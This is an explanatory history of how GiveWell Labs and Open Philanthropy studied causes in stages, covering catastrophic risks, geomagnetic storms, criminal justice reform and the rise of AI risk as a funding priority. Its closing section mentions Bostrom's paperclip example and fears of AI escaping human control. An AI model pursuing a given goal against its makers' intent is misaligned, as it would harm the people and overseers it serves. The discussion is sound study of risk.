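# Shallow investigations: how Open Philanthropy reviewed causes in stages

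## 2011 to 2013: why GiveWell Labs began to study causes in stages

A shallow investigation is a quick study of a problem that a philanthropist might spend money on. It originally took about 20 hours. A researcher spoke to a few experts, read what they recommended and wrote a short report, so that a funder could decide whether the problem was worth studying further. The method comes from GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, which began publishing these reports around 2013 through an experimental arm called GiveWell Labs. GiveWell Labs was renamed Open Philanthropy in August 2014 and Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It is now a large funder whose interests range from farm animal welfare to the risks of advanced AI.

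In its early years GiveWell compared charities, looking for those with evidence that another donation would improve lives cheaply. By 2012 it had two top charities and did not expect to find more soon, as its co-founder Holden Karnofsky recounted in *Some History Behind Our Shifting Approach to Research* (2012). Strong evidence existed for a small set of programmes, mostly in global health and nutrition, such as handing out insecticide-treated bednets. Governments and very large funders often ran those programmes together, and few charities focused on just one. When GiveWell asked charities what they would do with more money, many asked in return what GiveWell would like to fund.

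In *Announcing GiveWell Labs*, Karnofsky (2011) gave the new initiative a quarter of GiveWell's research time, at least $1 million that donors had promised in advance, and freedom to consider any giving opportunity in any field. The first plan, described in *GiveWell Labs* (Karnofsky, 2011), already had stages, but for projects rather than causes. GiveWell would gather ideas widely, find people who could turn the best ones into proposals with a rough cost, and then investigate the best proposals thoroughly.

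Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, brought the prospect of much larger sums. Tuna and Moskovitz meant to give away most of their wealth within their lifetimes. Tuna joined GiveWell's board in April 2011, and in *GiveWell and Good Ventures*, Karnofsky (2012) announced that the two organisations would "act as a single team" wherever their interests overlapped, while staying legally separate. This changed the problem, because a foundation with hundreds of millions to give has to hire people who specialise in something, while someone with $1,000 wants the name of a charity.

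### From charities to causes

GiveWell's *Strategic cause selection* (2012) described how its staff thought most large foundations worked. The philanthropist or president first picks broad areas "from the heart". The foundation's staff then consult people in the field, write a strategy and choose grantees. GiveWell had few complaints about the later steps. It offered no data for its working hypothesis that the choice of areas accounts for most of the difference in how much good a philanthropist does, and that philanthropists think about this step least. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025) repeats the complaint, opening with donors who support education because they once had an inspiring teacher.

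A year later, in *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs*, Karnofsky (2013) made the cause the unit of study. He defined a cause as a set of problems or opportunities whose people and organisations are likely to deal with one another, and whose evaluation requires overlapping knowledge. In a phone call recorded that August, *Flow Through Effects Conversation* (2013), he gave the example of someone who knows the organisations, people and ideas in malaria. That person can judge the next malaria project much faster, but the same knowledge is of little use for a project in open science, the movement to make research freely available and easy to check.

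GiveWell's staff had learned this in 2012, when they tried to evaluate the Cochrane Collaboration, which publishes reviews of medical evidence. They already knew its work well, but they could not get a basic sense of its situation without a miniature survey of who else paid for such work. The survey left them better placed to understand meta-research (efforts to improve how researchers work) than most other fields, and Karnofsky said this was why they chose it for their first longer study of a cause. In unfamiliar fields, their opinion of a project swung with each new fact. He also thought that a funder might have to commit to a cause for several years before good projects appeared at all, so a lack of ready projects was weak evidence that money could not help.

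Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student in computer science who wrote about how to choose between causes, reached the same view by reasoning alone. In *Conversation with Paul Christiano on Cause Prioritization Research* (2014), he told the researcher Katja Grace that there are too many charities to analyse and they change too quickly, while knowledge of a whole field stays useful for longer. He gave GiveWell's conclusion more weight than his own because GiveWell had tried to do the investigations.

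### From two phone calls to thirty

By May 2013 GiveWell had a list of about 100 causes that it might look into, according to the notes of its *Research Meeting* of 23 May. At its *Research meeting* of 9 May, staff had estimated that a researcher would need about 20 hours to get a sense of an area and of what people in it talk about, about three months to learn what a funder could do there, and longer still to find the best opportunities. At three months each, 100 causes would take one person 25 years. At 20 hours each, they would take 2,000 hours, or roughly one working year. The staff's estimates were based only on the experience of one analyst, Alexander Berger, with one cause, meta-research.

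Every study addressed the same three questions: what is the problem, what could anyone do about it, and who else is working on it? The answers help to assess a problem on three criteria. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects, and how much. Tractability is how likely it is that a funder can contribute to significant progress. Neglectedness is how little attention and money the problem gets relative to its importance, though the early documents usually discuss its opposite, crowdedness. Berger told Katja Grace in March 2014 that these criteria seemed intuitively correct.

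On the August call, Karnofsky described how a shallow investigation works. The investigator picks two or three people who know the field well and asks them who works in it and what those people are trying to do. The investigator then writes up notes of the conversations, reads two or three papers or whatever else the experts send, and drafts a report. Karnofsky said a researcher starts out knowing what a reader of one New Yorker article would know and ends with a somewhat more realistic picture of the debates and of the room left for a new funder.

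Not every study took the nominal 20 hours. The study of climate change took far longer because the literature is so large. That summer the staff also tried an even quicker first look, with 10 to 15 hours of work per topic. One of these quicker studies covered nuclear safety. After three conversations and an overview of the field, the staff had a good idea of how much money American foundations gave but did not know how the foundations spent it, they reported at GiveWell's *Research meeting* of 20 June 2013. A week later, the nuclear study was still the only one of the first five that was finished. The staff said at GiveWell's *Research meeting* of 27 June 2013 that the main cause of delay was waiting for experts to reply.

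A medium-depth investigation meant asking about 30 people basically the same questions over several months. Karnofsky wanted the larger number because two or three people may be unrepresentative. He had hoped to hand these studies to contractors but found no suitable ones, so GiveWell's staff slowly did them all. By September 2013 they had published ten shallow investigations and one of medium depth.

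Deep investigation meant sustained work on one cause, usually with grants and a dedicated staff member. GiveWell had nobody to spare for this, so Karnofsky (2013), in *Deep Investigations of New Causes*, proposed paying for knowledge instead, through trial consultancies, working groups and exploratory grants of around $100,000 that GiveWell would vet only lightly. Fifty such projects would cost $5 million, which he estimated was a fraction of one per cent of what Good Ventures would eventually give. Berger told Grace that funders learn by spending because people take a funder with money more seriously and seldom have proposals ready until they believe that funding exists.

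The staff studied causes at several depths at once rather than finishing each stage before starting the next, because they thought deep studies might teach them to do the quick ones better. They also favoured causes for which they had a workable plan and a suitable person, so convenience partly determined which causes came first.

GiveWell chose what to ask at each stage by one rule. According to its *GiveWell Labs update* of September 2013, the shallow and medium-depth studies sought the information most likely to change the staff's views per hour spent gathering it. By this rule, even a very important question was a poor choice if a month of reading would leave everyone's views unchanged. How crowded a cause was made a good question, and Karnofsky said on the August call that it was in some ways his favourite because it was so answerable. In *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes* (2012),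 he had reported that of 82 foundations GiveWell examined, two worked on nuclear non-proliferation, one on biological threats and none on any other potential global catastrophe apart from climate change. Counting foundations in this way is easier than estimating how much a nuclear war would harm humanity.

### What staging buys: an illustration

An invented example, with figures that do not come from GiveWell, illustrates the trade-off. Suppose the true merits of twenty causes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, where zero is the average cause. A shallow study estimates each merit with an independent error, also of standard deviation 1. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. The highest of twenty draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest estimate is about 1.87 × 1.41 ≈ 2.6. Half the variance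 in the estimates comes from error, so on average half of the highest estimate is error and that cause's true merit is about 1.3.

Now suppose a deep study has an error of only 0.5 but takes 500 hours (three months of full-time work), compared with 20 hours for a shallow one.

| Approach | Hours | Average true merit of the chosen cause |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow study of all twenty | 400 | about 1.3 |
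| The same, then deep study of the top three | 1,900 | about 1.6 |
| Shallow and deep study of all twenty | 10,400 | about 1.7 |

The staged search gets most of the available improvement in less than a fifth of the hours. Whether the last 0.1 is worth another 8,500 hours depends on what a unit of merit stands for. *The case of the missing cause prioritisation research* summarises an essay in which Christiano argued that some causes do orders of magnitude more good than others. If one unit means a factor of ten, the last 0.1 typically adds about a quarter more good, and a foundation with hundreds of millions to give should be willing to pay an analyst for four more years to get it. In 2013, GiveWell had enough money to do this but not enough analysts.

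The gap between the winner's score and its true merit is called the optimizer's curse. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased, because the top estimate is likely to be too high. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes their simplest case, in which three options are all worth zero, the estimates err by a standard deviation of 1, and the winner scores 0.85 on average. Smith and Winkler corrected some other figures in 2007 because of a simulation error, but the pattern in those figures held. The expected disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart.

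Their remedy is hierarchical Bayesian analysis. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes the same approach in an article from the following year. The analyst treats the options as members of one population and pulls each estimate towards the average, moving noisier estimates further. In the example of the twenty causes, this halves every score. Halving corrects the overestimate of the winner but doesn't change the order of the causes. Only new information can change which cause ranks first, and the later stages are meant to provide it.

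All of this assumes that the errors are independent. If every study overrates its cause by the same amount, the ranking stays the same but the scores are too high, which matters when a funder compares the top cause with something outside the list, such as bednets. A bias specific to one cause does more damage if it persists through every stage. Experts have often spent their careers on a problem, and thirty of them may be as enthusiastic about it as the first two. Suppose that half the variance of each shallow error is a bias of this kind, and that the deep study repeats it and adds its own error of 0.5. Deep study of the top three then raises the average true merit from 1.3 to only about 1.4, yet it makes the funder more confident. At GiveWell's *Research Meeting* of 30 May 2013, staff discussed a similar worry about their quickest studies, that two conversations might leave their decisions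 just as arbitrary while making them more certain. They agreed that the choice of experts mattered most, which is sensible, but newcomers to a field will find it hard to choose experts well.

### Objections in 2013

On the August call, which also included Carl Shulman, Robert Wiblin and Nick Beckstead, Christiano praised the shallow investigations but argued that GiveWell should put somewhat more of its effort into studying long-run effects. The participants called these flow-through effects, meaning the indirect consequences that follow an intervention's immediate results. Christiano said that very little was known about how poverty relief, economic growth or faster technological progress affect the world over the long run, even though the answer could decide which causes are worth supporting. Another participant said that GiveWell had worked hard to estimate precisely how many infant deaths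 a bednet prevents, but might have learned more by asking how lower infant mortality affects a country over 50, 100 or 1,000 years.

Karnofsky agreed that the questions were very important but doubted that an hour spent on them would teach him much. In his experience, rough cost-effectiveness estimates changed a great deal once someone looked at the details, so he would not trust a calculation about the distant future enough to drop a cause that looked promising and uncrowded. He preferred to learn first what the causes involved and to consider long-run effects only after GiveWell had a list of priority causes and specialists working on them. When pressed on whether such analysis had ever changed his priorities, he conceded that it had once, when he went from favouring education in the United States to favouring aid to poor countries. But a calculation alone had not convinced him. He had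 also travelled overseas and tested the conclusion on many people.

Callers questioned this. One suggested that animal welfare could be set aside quickly, because healthier people go on to do useful things, while treating chickens better has no such further benefit. Karnofsky accepted this reasoning as a first guess but did not consider the question settled, because people who do something unusually well often cause good effects that nobody foresaw. Another caller thought the two kinds of question were more alike than Karnofsky did. They argued that asking what science does for the world is much like asking what philanthropy does for science, and that it is hard to say whether a field has enough money without some idea of how much it should have.

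Karnofsky's reply has some support from Berger, who told Grace the following March that he and Karnofsky disagreed about the size of indirect effects, but that this seemed to play little part in their disagreements over what to prioritise. The reply is a good defence of the order of work when only a handful of studies were finished, but a weaker reason to leave indirect effects until last. Investigators who value information only for its chance of changing their minds will neglect questions on which they don't expect to change them, though some of those questions may determine how causes rank. Karnofsky himself expected that whether to care most about total economic output, happiness or the survival of humanity would remain a giant judgement call, with a huge effect on what to fund. Even if the analysis is put off, whoever decides which causes to study makes that judgement by intuition. Wiblin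 proposed a test in which half a dozen people would work on long-run effects for a couple of years and publish the result even if they failed. Karnofsky said he would love to see someone else try it.

The other objection came from a reader, Uri Katz, in the comments on the September 2013 update. Katz asked whether GiveWell, when it calls a cause well funded, considers that the money may be badly spent. The best organisations in a crowded field might be the ones that its funders overlook. GiveWell had used a similar criterion in 2012, when it listed good results by existing funders as a sign that a cause had room for more, but its three questions of 2013 covered existing funders only by asking who they were.

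Berger replied that GiveWell started with how much money a field gets because an outsider can find that out quickly, while learning how well the field uses the money takes longer. He added that whether a cause looks crowded depends on how it is defined. Many foundations worked on criminal justice and migration, but few supported Mark Kleiman's particular ideas on criminal justice or Michael Clemens's on migration, so a cause defined around those ideas looked underfunded. Global health was crowded too, but GiveWell still believed that bednets were underfunded.

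When Katz pressed the point, Berger conceded that GiveWell would probably miss some good opportunities in crowded causes. This bias is damaging because it always counts against the same causes, and later stages cannot correct it for causes that never reach them. As an informal safeguard, Berger said GiveWell would look more closely at a cause that seemed crowded if it heard from a credible source that the cause still held exceptional opportunities.

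## 2013 to 2017: which causes the stages selected, and where they failed

By June 2014 GiveWell Labs had finished enough shallow investigations to start ranking causes. It kept one list for US policy and another for global catastrophic risks, meaning risks severe enough to change humanity's long-term course for the worse. In *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, Berger expected such risks to do well on importance and neglectedness, because much of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe goes to future generations, who cannot hold today's institutions to account. He expected them to do badly on tractability, because humanity has little experience with such events and a funder would struggle to know whether it had made one less likely.

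### Sorting the catastrophic risks

Asteroids were the easiest risk to put numbers on. The US National Research Council had estimated in 2010 that an asteroid big enough to possibly cause a global catastrophe strikes about once in 700,000 years, which is a chance of about 1 in 7,000 per century. But NASA had tracked 93 per cent of the asteroids of that size and found none on course to hit the Earth in the next few centuries. The remaining risk came from the untracked 7 per cent, with a chance of roughly 1 in 100,000 that one would hit over the next century.

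Estimates of the risk from volcanoes differed by several orders of magnitude. As Berger understood it, eruptions large enough to cause major crop failures happen at most once in 10,000 years, or a chance of up to 1 per cent per century. A volcanic disaster might therefore be a thousand times as likely as an asteroid disaster. But volcanoes did badly on tractability, because nobody can prevent an eruption and scientists can predict one only to a limited extent.

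Berger also had a general reason to rank natural risks below man-made ones. *Homo sapiens* has existed for several hundred thousand years. If the species had faced a 10 per cent chance of extinction every 10,000 years, its chance of surviving 300,000 years would have been 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. The natural risk of extinction is therefore probably lower than that. Nuclear weapons and biotechnology are only decades old, so the same reasoning can't show that the risks from them are low.

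Berger acknowledged that survival may be weaker evidence than it looks, because an extinct species leaves nobody to study its record. The limit is also loose. A risk of 1 per cent per 10,000 years would have left a 74 per cent chance of surviving until now, so our survival hardly rules it out. The argument also covers only extinction, not disasters that kill billions and leave survivors. Still, a 10 per cent chance per 10,000 years is only about 0.1 per cent per century, whereas Berger guessed that each risk on his shortlist might have a 1 per cent chance or more of causing extreme harm within 50 to 100 years.

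The shortlist was biosecurity, geoengineering (here, cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight) and, more tentatively, artificial intelligence. Nuclear weapons could do as much damage, but foundations already spent tens of millions of dollars a year on reducing that risk. Climate change attracted hundreds of millions. Berger knew of no other catastrophic risk on which philanthropists spent as much as $10 million.

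Berger put biosecurity first. The field covers natural pandemics, bioterrorism, biological weapons and research that could be misused, so it combined a credible present threat, especially from influenza, with a more speculative future threat from engineered pathogens. The US government spent about $5 billion on it in 2012, but Berger knew of only one American foundation in the field, the Skoll Global Threats Fund. By total spending, biosecurity was the most crowded cause on the shortlist, but Berger saw the government's billions as money that a philanthropist might influence.

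Open Philanthropy ranked biosecurity first again in March 2015, this time partly because it suited a full-time specialist. The field involves governments, international bodies, charities and companies, and requires weighing preparations for the next flu season against preparations for threats decades away. Geoengineering, geomagnetic storms and AI came next. The staff had also stopped trying to commit to a few causes in advance. They now kept a longer list and looked for a "big bet", a grant of at least $5 million or a full-time hire, wherever a high-priority cause offered an outstanding opportunity. A lower-ranked cause could easily overtake a higher one under this system, and biosecurity did have to wait. By the time Karnofsky reviewed the year in *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, specialists in criminal justice, farm animal welfare and AI had already started work, while the biosecurity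 specialist had only just accepted the job.

The Covid-19 pandemic began less than five years after the 2015 ranking. That supports the staff's view of the threat, but it is little evidence of whether their grants reduced it.

### Geomagnetic storms: what a longer study added

Geomagnetic storms are natural, but humanity's long survival is weak evidence about the danger they pose today, because earlier humans had no power grids. Eruptions on the sun throw magnetised matter at the Earth, disturbing its magnetic field and driving currents through long power lines. The fear is that an extreme storm would destroy enough large transformers to black out whole continents for months or years.

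GiveWell's staff finished a shallow study in May 2014, since updated as Open Philanthropy's *Geomagnetic Storms*, and found that experts disagreed about how much damage a storm could do. John Kappenman, a consultant, believed a storm expected once in 100 to 200 years could cause a global blackout lasting years. An association of the North American power industry thought only older transformers would be damaged, and according to the US Department of Homeland Security, the more extreme estimates all came from Kappenman. The staff had read official risk assessments and interviewed one expert, Kappenman, and they guessed, with low confidence, that he overstated the danger.

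Later that year Open Philanthropy asked David Roodman, then a consultant and later an employee, to investigate geomagnetic storms further. Roodman admitted on the GiveWell blog (2015) that he had never heard of them before. Kappenman had argued that a once-in-a-century storm would be ten times as intense as the one that blacked out most of Québec in 1989. *Geomagnetic Storms* (Roodman 2015) traced this factor of ten to a report that a 1921 storm had produced 20 volts per kilometre in a Swedish telegraph line. Roodman followed the citations back through a 1992 conference paper, a 1961 article and a 1943 encyclopaedia to a 1925 book by David Stenquist, a Swedish telegraph engineer.

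Stenquist had estimated the voltage from which wires melted. Some copper wires melted, so it must have reached 6.3 volts per kilometre, but the iron wires didn't, so it could not have reached 20. He settled on about 10, but later writers treated his upper limit of 20 as a measurement. Correcting the mistake halves Kappenman's figure for the 1921 storm, to a magnetic change of about 2,500 nanotesla per minute. A Swedish observatory recorded 2,688 in 1982, so the 1921 storm may have been no worse than modern ones. On a broader index of magnetic disturbance, the Carrington event of 1859 was at most twice as strong as the 1989 storm.

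Roodman then estimated the chance of another Carrington event. A widely quoted study by Pete Riley had put it at 12 per cent per decade. Riley assumed that storms follow a power law, in which each doubling of strength cuts the number of storms by the same fraction. In an analysis of 373 storms for Open Philanthropy, Roodman found that this pattern fitted the smaller storms but predicted too many large ones. A more flexible curve fitted the large storms better and gave a chance of 0.33 per cent per decade, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0 to 4 per cent. He thought this central estimate looked a little low, since it implied only a 6.6 per cent chance of a Carrington event in the 200 years since the industrial revolution, a period in which one occurred. A reader pointed him to a Bayesian analysis whose estimate fell between those from the two curves.

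In *Coming Down to Earth*, Roodman (2015) was less reassured about the transformers. Engineers who had run heavy currents through them reported little damage, but eight transformers in South Africa deteriorated over weeks or months after a storm in 2003. Moderate storms might therefore do slow harm that people watching for a sudden meltdown would miss. Roodman put the chance of a catastrophe at well under 1 per cent per decade and argued that a few million dollars of research might prevent trillions in damage.

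Open Philanthropy made a modest grant instead of hiring a specialist. According to its *University of Cape Town — Geomagnetics Research* (2016), it recommended $493,425 over three years for Trevor Gaunt, who had reported on the South African failures, and described the field as a "medium-priority area". Staff forecast at the time a 20 per cent chance that a proposal for wide policy change would follow within ten years.

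Roodman's months of work confirmed the staff's guess from May 2014, so it added little to the ranking. But it gave the staff reasons for the guess, and Roodman found a concrete use for half a million dollars. He also found an error that experts had been copying from one another for decades, so another thirty interviews could easily have missed it.

### Criminal justice reform: a commitment and a slow exit

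People with a broad view of American politics had told GiveWell's staff that progress on criminal justice reform was unusually likely, because state budgets were tight, crime was low and conservatives had begun to support changes that progressives had long wanted. Open Philanthropy's medium-depth study, *Criminal Justice Reform* (2014), noted that more than two dozen states had passed reform packages since 2007. About 2.2 million Americans were in prison or jail. The staff thought that a 10 per cent cut in the prison population, with no loss of public safety, was a reasonable near-term goal, but they were very uncertain how much a given amount of money would achieve.

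They also knew whom they might fund. The researchers Mark Kleiman and Angela Hawken favoured "swift and certain" punishment, in which someone on probation who fails a drug test goes to jail at once for a few days, instead of running a small risk of a long sentence. In a randomised trial in Hawaii, people on this kind of probation were 55 per cent less likely than a control group to be arrested for a new crime. In *Our Writeup on Criminal Justice Reform*, Karnofsky (2014) conceded that some other causes had higher stakes and some were more neglected, but he saw few with such a clear window of opportunity.

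The next step was to hire a programme officer. GiveWell's *Incoming Program Officer for criminal justice reform* (2015) introduced Chloe Cockburn, who came from the American Civil Liberties Union's campaign against mass incarceration and would recommend at least $5 million in grants a year. In GiveWell's *The process of hiring our first cause-specific Program Officer* (2015), the staff counted the choice among their highest-stakes decisions so far. The basic question of whether locking up fewer people leads to more crime was still open. Roodman (2017) addressed it in *Reasonable Doubt*, two years after Cockburn started, when the programme was already well under way. He found little strong evidence that modest cuts in imprisonment would harm society.

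The programme also grew beyond the field the staff had studied. In 2013 criminal justice looked neglected largely because few funders supported Kleiman's ideas. By 2021 Cockburn's team described its aim as building the power of leaders directly affected by the justice system. That may be a good strategy, but the 2013 evidence of neglect did not cover it.

In 2021 the criminal justice programme left Open Philanthropy and became a separate organisation, Just Impact. Open Philanthropy's *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization* reported more than $130 million in grants over the previous six years and promised about $50 million more over the next three and a half. Open Philanthropy's staff praised the team's work but had concluded that money did more good in poor countries. They had valued each year of imprisonment averted at $50,000 and looked for at least a hundredfold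 return, which meant paying at most $500 per year averted. By 2019 they believed that GiveWell's top charities could absorb large sums at a return closer to a thousandfold. Cockburn said in 2020 that she could demonstrate a return of about 250-fold for her programme, though she thought the true figure was higher.

Sempere (2022), in *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy’s Bet On Criminal Justice Reform*, counted $199.6 million in grants from 2013 to 2021 and argued that Open Philanthropy could have seen sooner that the cause was unpromising. He compared costs per QALY, a year of life in full health. He assumed that spending $2 billion to $20 billion on reforming the whole system would have a 1 to 10 per cent chance of cutting the prison population by a quarter to three quarters.

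| Use of the money | Sempere's average cost per QALY | His range |
|---|---|---|
| Reform of the whole US system | $8,160 | $1,300 to $290,000 |
| Reducing the population of Rikers, a notorious New York jail | $837 | $200 to $19,000 |
| Cash for poor households (GiveDirectly) | $690 | $160 to $2,700 |
| Bednets (Against Malaria Foundation) | $245 | $90 to $800 |

Sempere first estimated an average of $76,000 for reform of the whole system, which he got by averaging the ratio of cost to benefit. Commenters pointed out that he should divide the average cost by the average benefit instead, and he corrected the figure. His thirtyfold gap between systemic reform and bednets is still unreliable, because his inputs are subjective guesses and his main model leaves out the money that states save on prisons, any crimes by people released early, and the effects on families. There is little dispute that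 bednets are more cost-effective, since Open Philanthropy's own figures put the programme at about a quarter of the value of GiveWell's top charities.

Sempere also complained that about half the money came after Open Philanthropy had published its doubts in 2019. Open Philanthropy staff replied that the budget had stayed at about $25 million a year from 2017 to 2021, and that grants appeared to jump in 2019 because the website records the full value of a multi-year grant at the start. They said they had left slowly on purpose, since charities will not expand, and good specialists will not take jobs, if a funder might suddenly disappear. They also said that working with Cockburn had taught them a lot about funding advocacy. Sempere answered that earlier grants had not committed so much money so far ahead, and he remained puzzled by the timing.

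The reply is a good defence of a slow exit. It also shows that choosing the wrong cause can be expensive, because the funder keeps paying for years after changing its mind. The early studies could not have prevented this mistake, since they compared criminal justice mainly with other US policy causes. In early 2016, when Cockburn had already been at work for months, Karnofsky reported that the staff had only started to think about how to compare such grants with GiveWell's top charities.

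### Why the method failed in biology

Open Philanthropy hoped to choose its scientific causes in the same way. But by May 2015, Karnofsky had found that it took "a major project" to learn as much about one scientific cause as a shallow investigation revealed about causes in other fields (*Our Updated Agenda for Science Philanthropy*, 2015). The staff tried anyway, starting with biology. They listed about 40 areas and singled out about 15, using their intuitions and rough figures for each problem's size and existing funding (Open Philanthropy, *Update on Investigating Neglected Goals in Biological Research*). Scientific advisers then spent about a month on each of several fields, including ageing, obesity and antiviral drugs that work against many viruses.

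The advisers learned which technical problems mattered and where research was moving quickly. They could not tell what advances were realistic and by when, how much more money a field could use well, or how much of the important work would happen without Open Philanthropy. The list of promising areas hardly changed, perhaps because the first guesses were good. But GiveWell had designed these studies to gather the information most likely to change its staff's minds, and by that standard the results did not justify spending a month on each field. The staff could not think of an affordable study that would do better.

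In policy and catastrophic risks, an outsider could learn a lot from the size of the threat and the number of funders. The asteroid and volcano estimates differed by up to a factor of a thousand, so even a crude study could tell them apart. For the diseases on the biology list, the healthy years lost annually differed by a factor of only about three where the staff had figures. Research funding varied more widely, but a small budget is a reason to give only if more money would speed up discovery, and judging that requires forecasting the science.

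The staff also held biology to a higher standard than they had biosecurity. In 2014 Berger still considered it an open question what to fund in biosecurity. Open Philanthropy looked for a specialist who could answer that question, but it treated similar ignorance about biology as a reason not to hire one.

Open Philanthropy instead let generalist scientific advisers search about a dozen areas for outstanding grants. They had already found some, including one to Target Malaria, which develops genetic methods of controlling the mosquitoes that carry the disease. Open Philanthropy estimated that this grant would save lives at between a twentieth and a fifth of the cost of saving them with bednets. The estimate assumes that the money makes a successful project happen two to ten months sooner, a kind of forecast that the studies of whole fields had not produced. The staff were excited by the new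 approach but said it was unclear whether hiring specialists for a couple of areas would have worked better.

### Fewer published studies

Most of the biology reports stayed private because the advisers did not want to publish rough internal documents without a lot of extra work, and Open Philanthropy decided that this work was not worth the advisers' time. A backlog had been growing for years. In October, *Update on Open Philanthropy Project* (Karnofsky, 2014) mentioned several policy studies that nobody had yet written up. By March 2015 there were many investigations to write up, because staff were prioritizing new ones. A year later Karnofsky acknowledged that staff had never finished or published some of the write-ups.

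Open Philanthropy also stopped publishing detailed accounts of most grants in September 2016. Karnofsky (2016) gave the reasons in *Update on How We’re Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*. He argued that GiveWell has to explain nearly everything because it exists mainly to make recommendations to the public. Open Philanthropy's mission was to give as effectively as possible and share what it learned, which did not require justifying every decision in public. Its reasoning had also become harder to explain. Two blog posts on AI had taken him more than 70 hours and still gave only an outline. He added that publishing could help opponents anticipate a grantee's plans, and that the most useful criticism came from specialists, not general readers. He promised to keep explaining major decisions and to list nearly all grants with their dates, amounts and recipients.

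The drawbacks he described were real, but he probably undervalued criticism from strangers. A reader offered Roodman a better way to estimate the risk of extreme storms, and commenters found a roughly ninefold error in Sempere's headline figure. They could do this only because Roodman and Sempere had published their methods. Sempere read several of Open Philanthropy's public writings and still could not tell why it had put so much money into criminal justice.

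A list of grants also shows only the causes that were selected. Without the unpublished studies, an outsider cannot see why the staff rejected a cause, whether two interviews were enough to reject it, or whether it has since become more promising. Berger's 2013 safeguard was to take a second look at a crowded cause when a credible source reported exceptional opportunities. This could work only if the source knew that the staff had rejected the cause, and why.

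## 2007 to 2026: how AI risk became a funding priority

Artificial intelligence was last on Berger's tentative shortlist in 2014. By 2026 it accounted for about half of the organisation's giving. Karnofsky did most to bring this about, although he began as a sceptic. He wrote in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016) that he first heard the arguments about AI risk in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell.

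Acquaintances introduced Karnofsky to the ideas of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky feared that a very powerful AI might pursue goals at odds with human values. Karnofsky followed the basic logic but noticed hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed it. He assumed the experts had strong counterarguments and hadn't bothered to state them.

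In 2012 Karnofsky published his objections at length. His main technical objection was that he saw little reason to expect dangerous agents, which choose and take actions to reach a goal, instead of useful tools, which work out the options and leave the choice to a person. He guessed that the experts had this counterargument in mind. He also rejected a claim he had heard from many of the institute's supporters, that its goal was important enough to justify a donation even if the chance of success was infinitesimal. The institute itself opposed such reasoning.

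In December 2013 a reader, Peter Hurford, asked in the comments on GiveWell's blog why GiveWell was ignoring the control of AI. Karnofsky replied the next day that the staff would look into it fairly soon, and that their priorities depended partly on how easily they could learn about a cause. The shallow investigation began in January 2014. By the end of April the staff had interviewed three senior computer scientists, including Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook.

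In June of that year, Berger and Karnofsky disagreed in print. Berger believed that most academic AI researchers did not see powerful autonomous agents as a substantial risk, and he was inclined to defer to them. But he had not seen credible researchers defend this view in a rigorous public assessment. He thought such an assessment might be worth paying for, even if it showed that the researchers were right. If GiveWell did pursue AI, he expected it to spend less on AI than on biosecurity or geoengineering.

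In a note added to Berger's post, Karnofsky wrote that he found AI more promising "to a fairly substantial degree", because the stakes could justify the work even if it had little chance of making a difference. He wanted to know whether researchers were inactive because they had good reason to be confident or were neglecting useful work, and he guessed the latter. Both men had noticed that this assessment was missing, but Berger would have deferred to the experts until it existed, while Karnofsky was ready to act without it.

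### A book, a conference and a first grant

Later in 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how AI might escape human control. Karnofsky had skimmed it before its release and thought it made much the same case as MIRI, but more clearly. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, the book won praise from public figures, and Russell agreed that the problem of aligning AI with human values was real. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and he saw no AI researcher use the distinction he had drawn between tools and agents. Friends in the field told him that many of Bostrom's points were new to their colleagues.

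The staff paused their study when they learned that the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run charity, was planning a conference on the subject in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Howie Lempel, who worked on catastrophic risks, attended for Open Philanthropy with Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student who advised it on AI. Afterwards many prominent researchers signed an open letter calling for work to keep AI "robust and beneficial", and Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for such research.

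Open Philanthropy described the conference as "a major update" in March 2015 and named AI as a priority. It still ranked biosecurity first, though it thought AI might be the one risk more likely than biosecurity risks to cause a massive disruption of civilisation. It was also unsure how much room Musk's funding had left for other funders.

To find out, the staff followed the institute's first competition for research money. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), nearly 300 applicants competed for about $6 million. Lempel reviewed the first round with Dario Amodei, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy who was then an AI researcher at Baidu and is now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. They found more promising proposals than the money could cover. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, about a sixth of the final total, so that the institute could fund all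 the proposals its expert panel rated strongest. The extra money also solved a problem with Musk's donation, which had to be paid out in equal parts over three years and would have been left partly unspent if the panel chose any shorter projects.

The competition funded 37 projects, on subjects from learning human preferences to controlling autonomous weapons. But some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew between rounds. The staff thought the small budgets might have discouraged them, and that this might partly explain why the winning projects included rather little on deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems.

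### What the August 2015 report found

Open Philanthropy published its study of AI risk in August 2015. In the report, now online as Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the organization answered its usual three questions.

The staff thought machines might plausibly match people at many or all intellectual tasks this century. In a survey they relied on, many AI researchers saw a substantial chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs within 10 to 40 years, and many put the chance of this happening within 10 years at 10 per cent.

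The staff worried about losing control of such machines. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI in charge of a factory has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible and converts the Earth into paperclips. The AI may fully understand what its makers wanted, but it causes harm by pursuing the goal they gave it. The staff added that a fairly small gain in intelligence over our ancestors seems to have given humans power over every other species, and that researchers had made much more progress in teaching machines facts than in teaching them suitable values.

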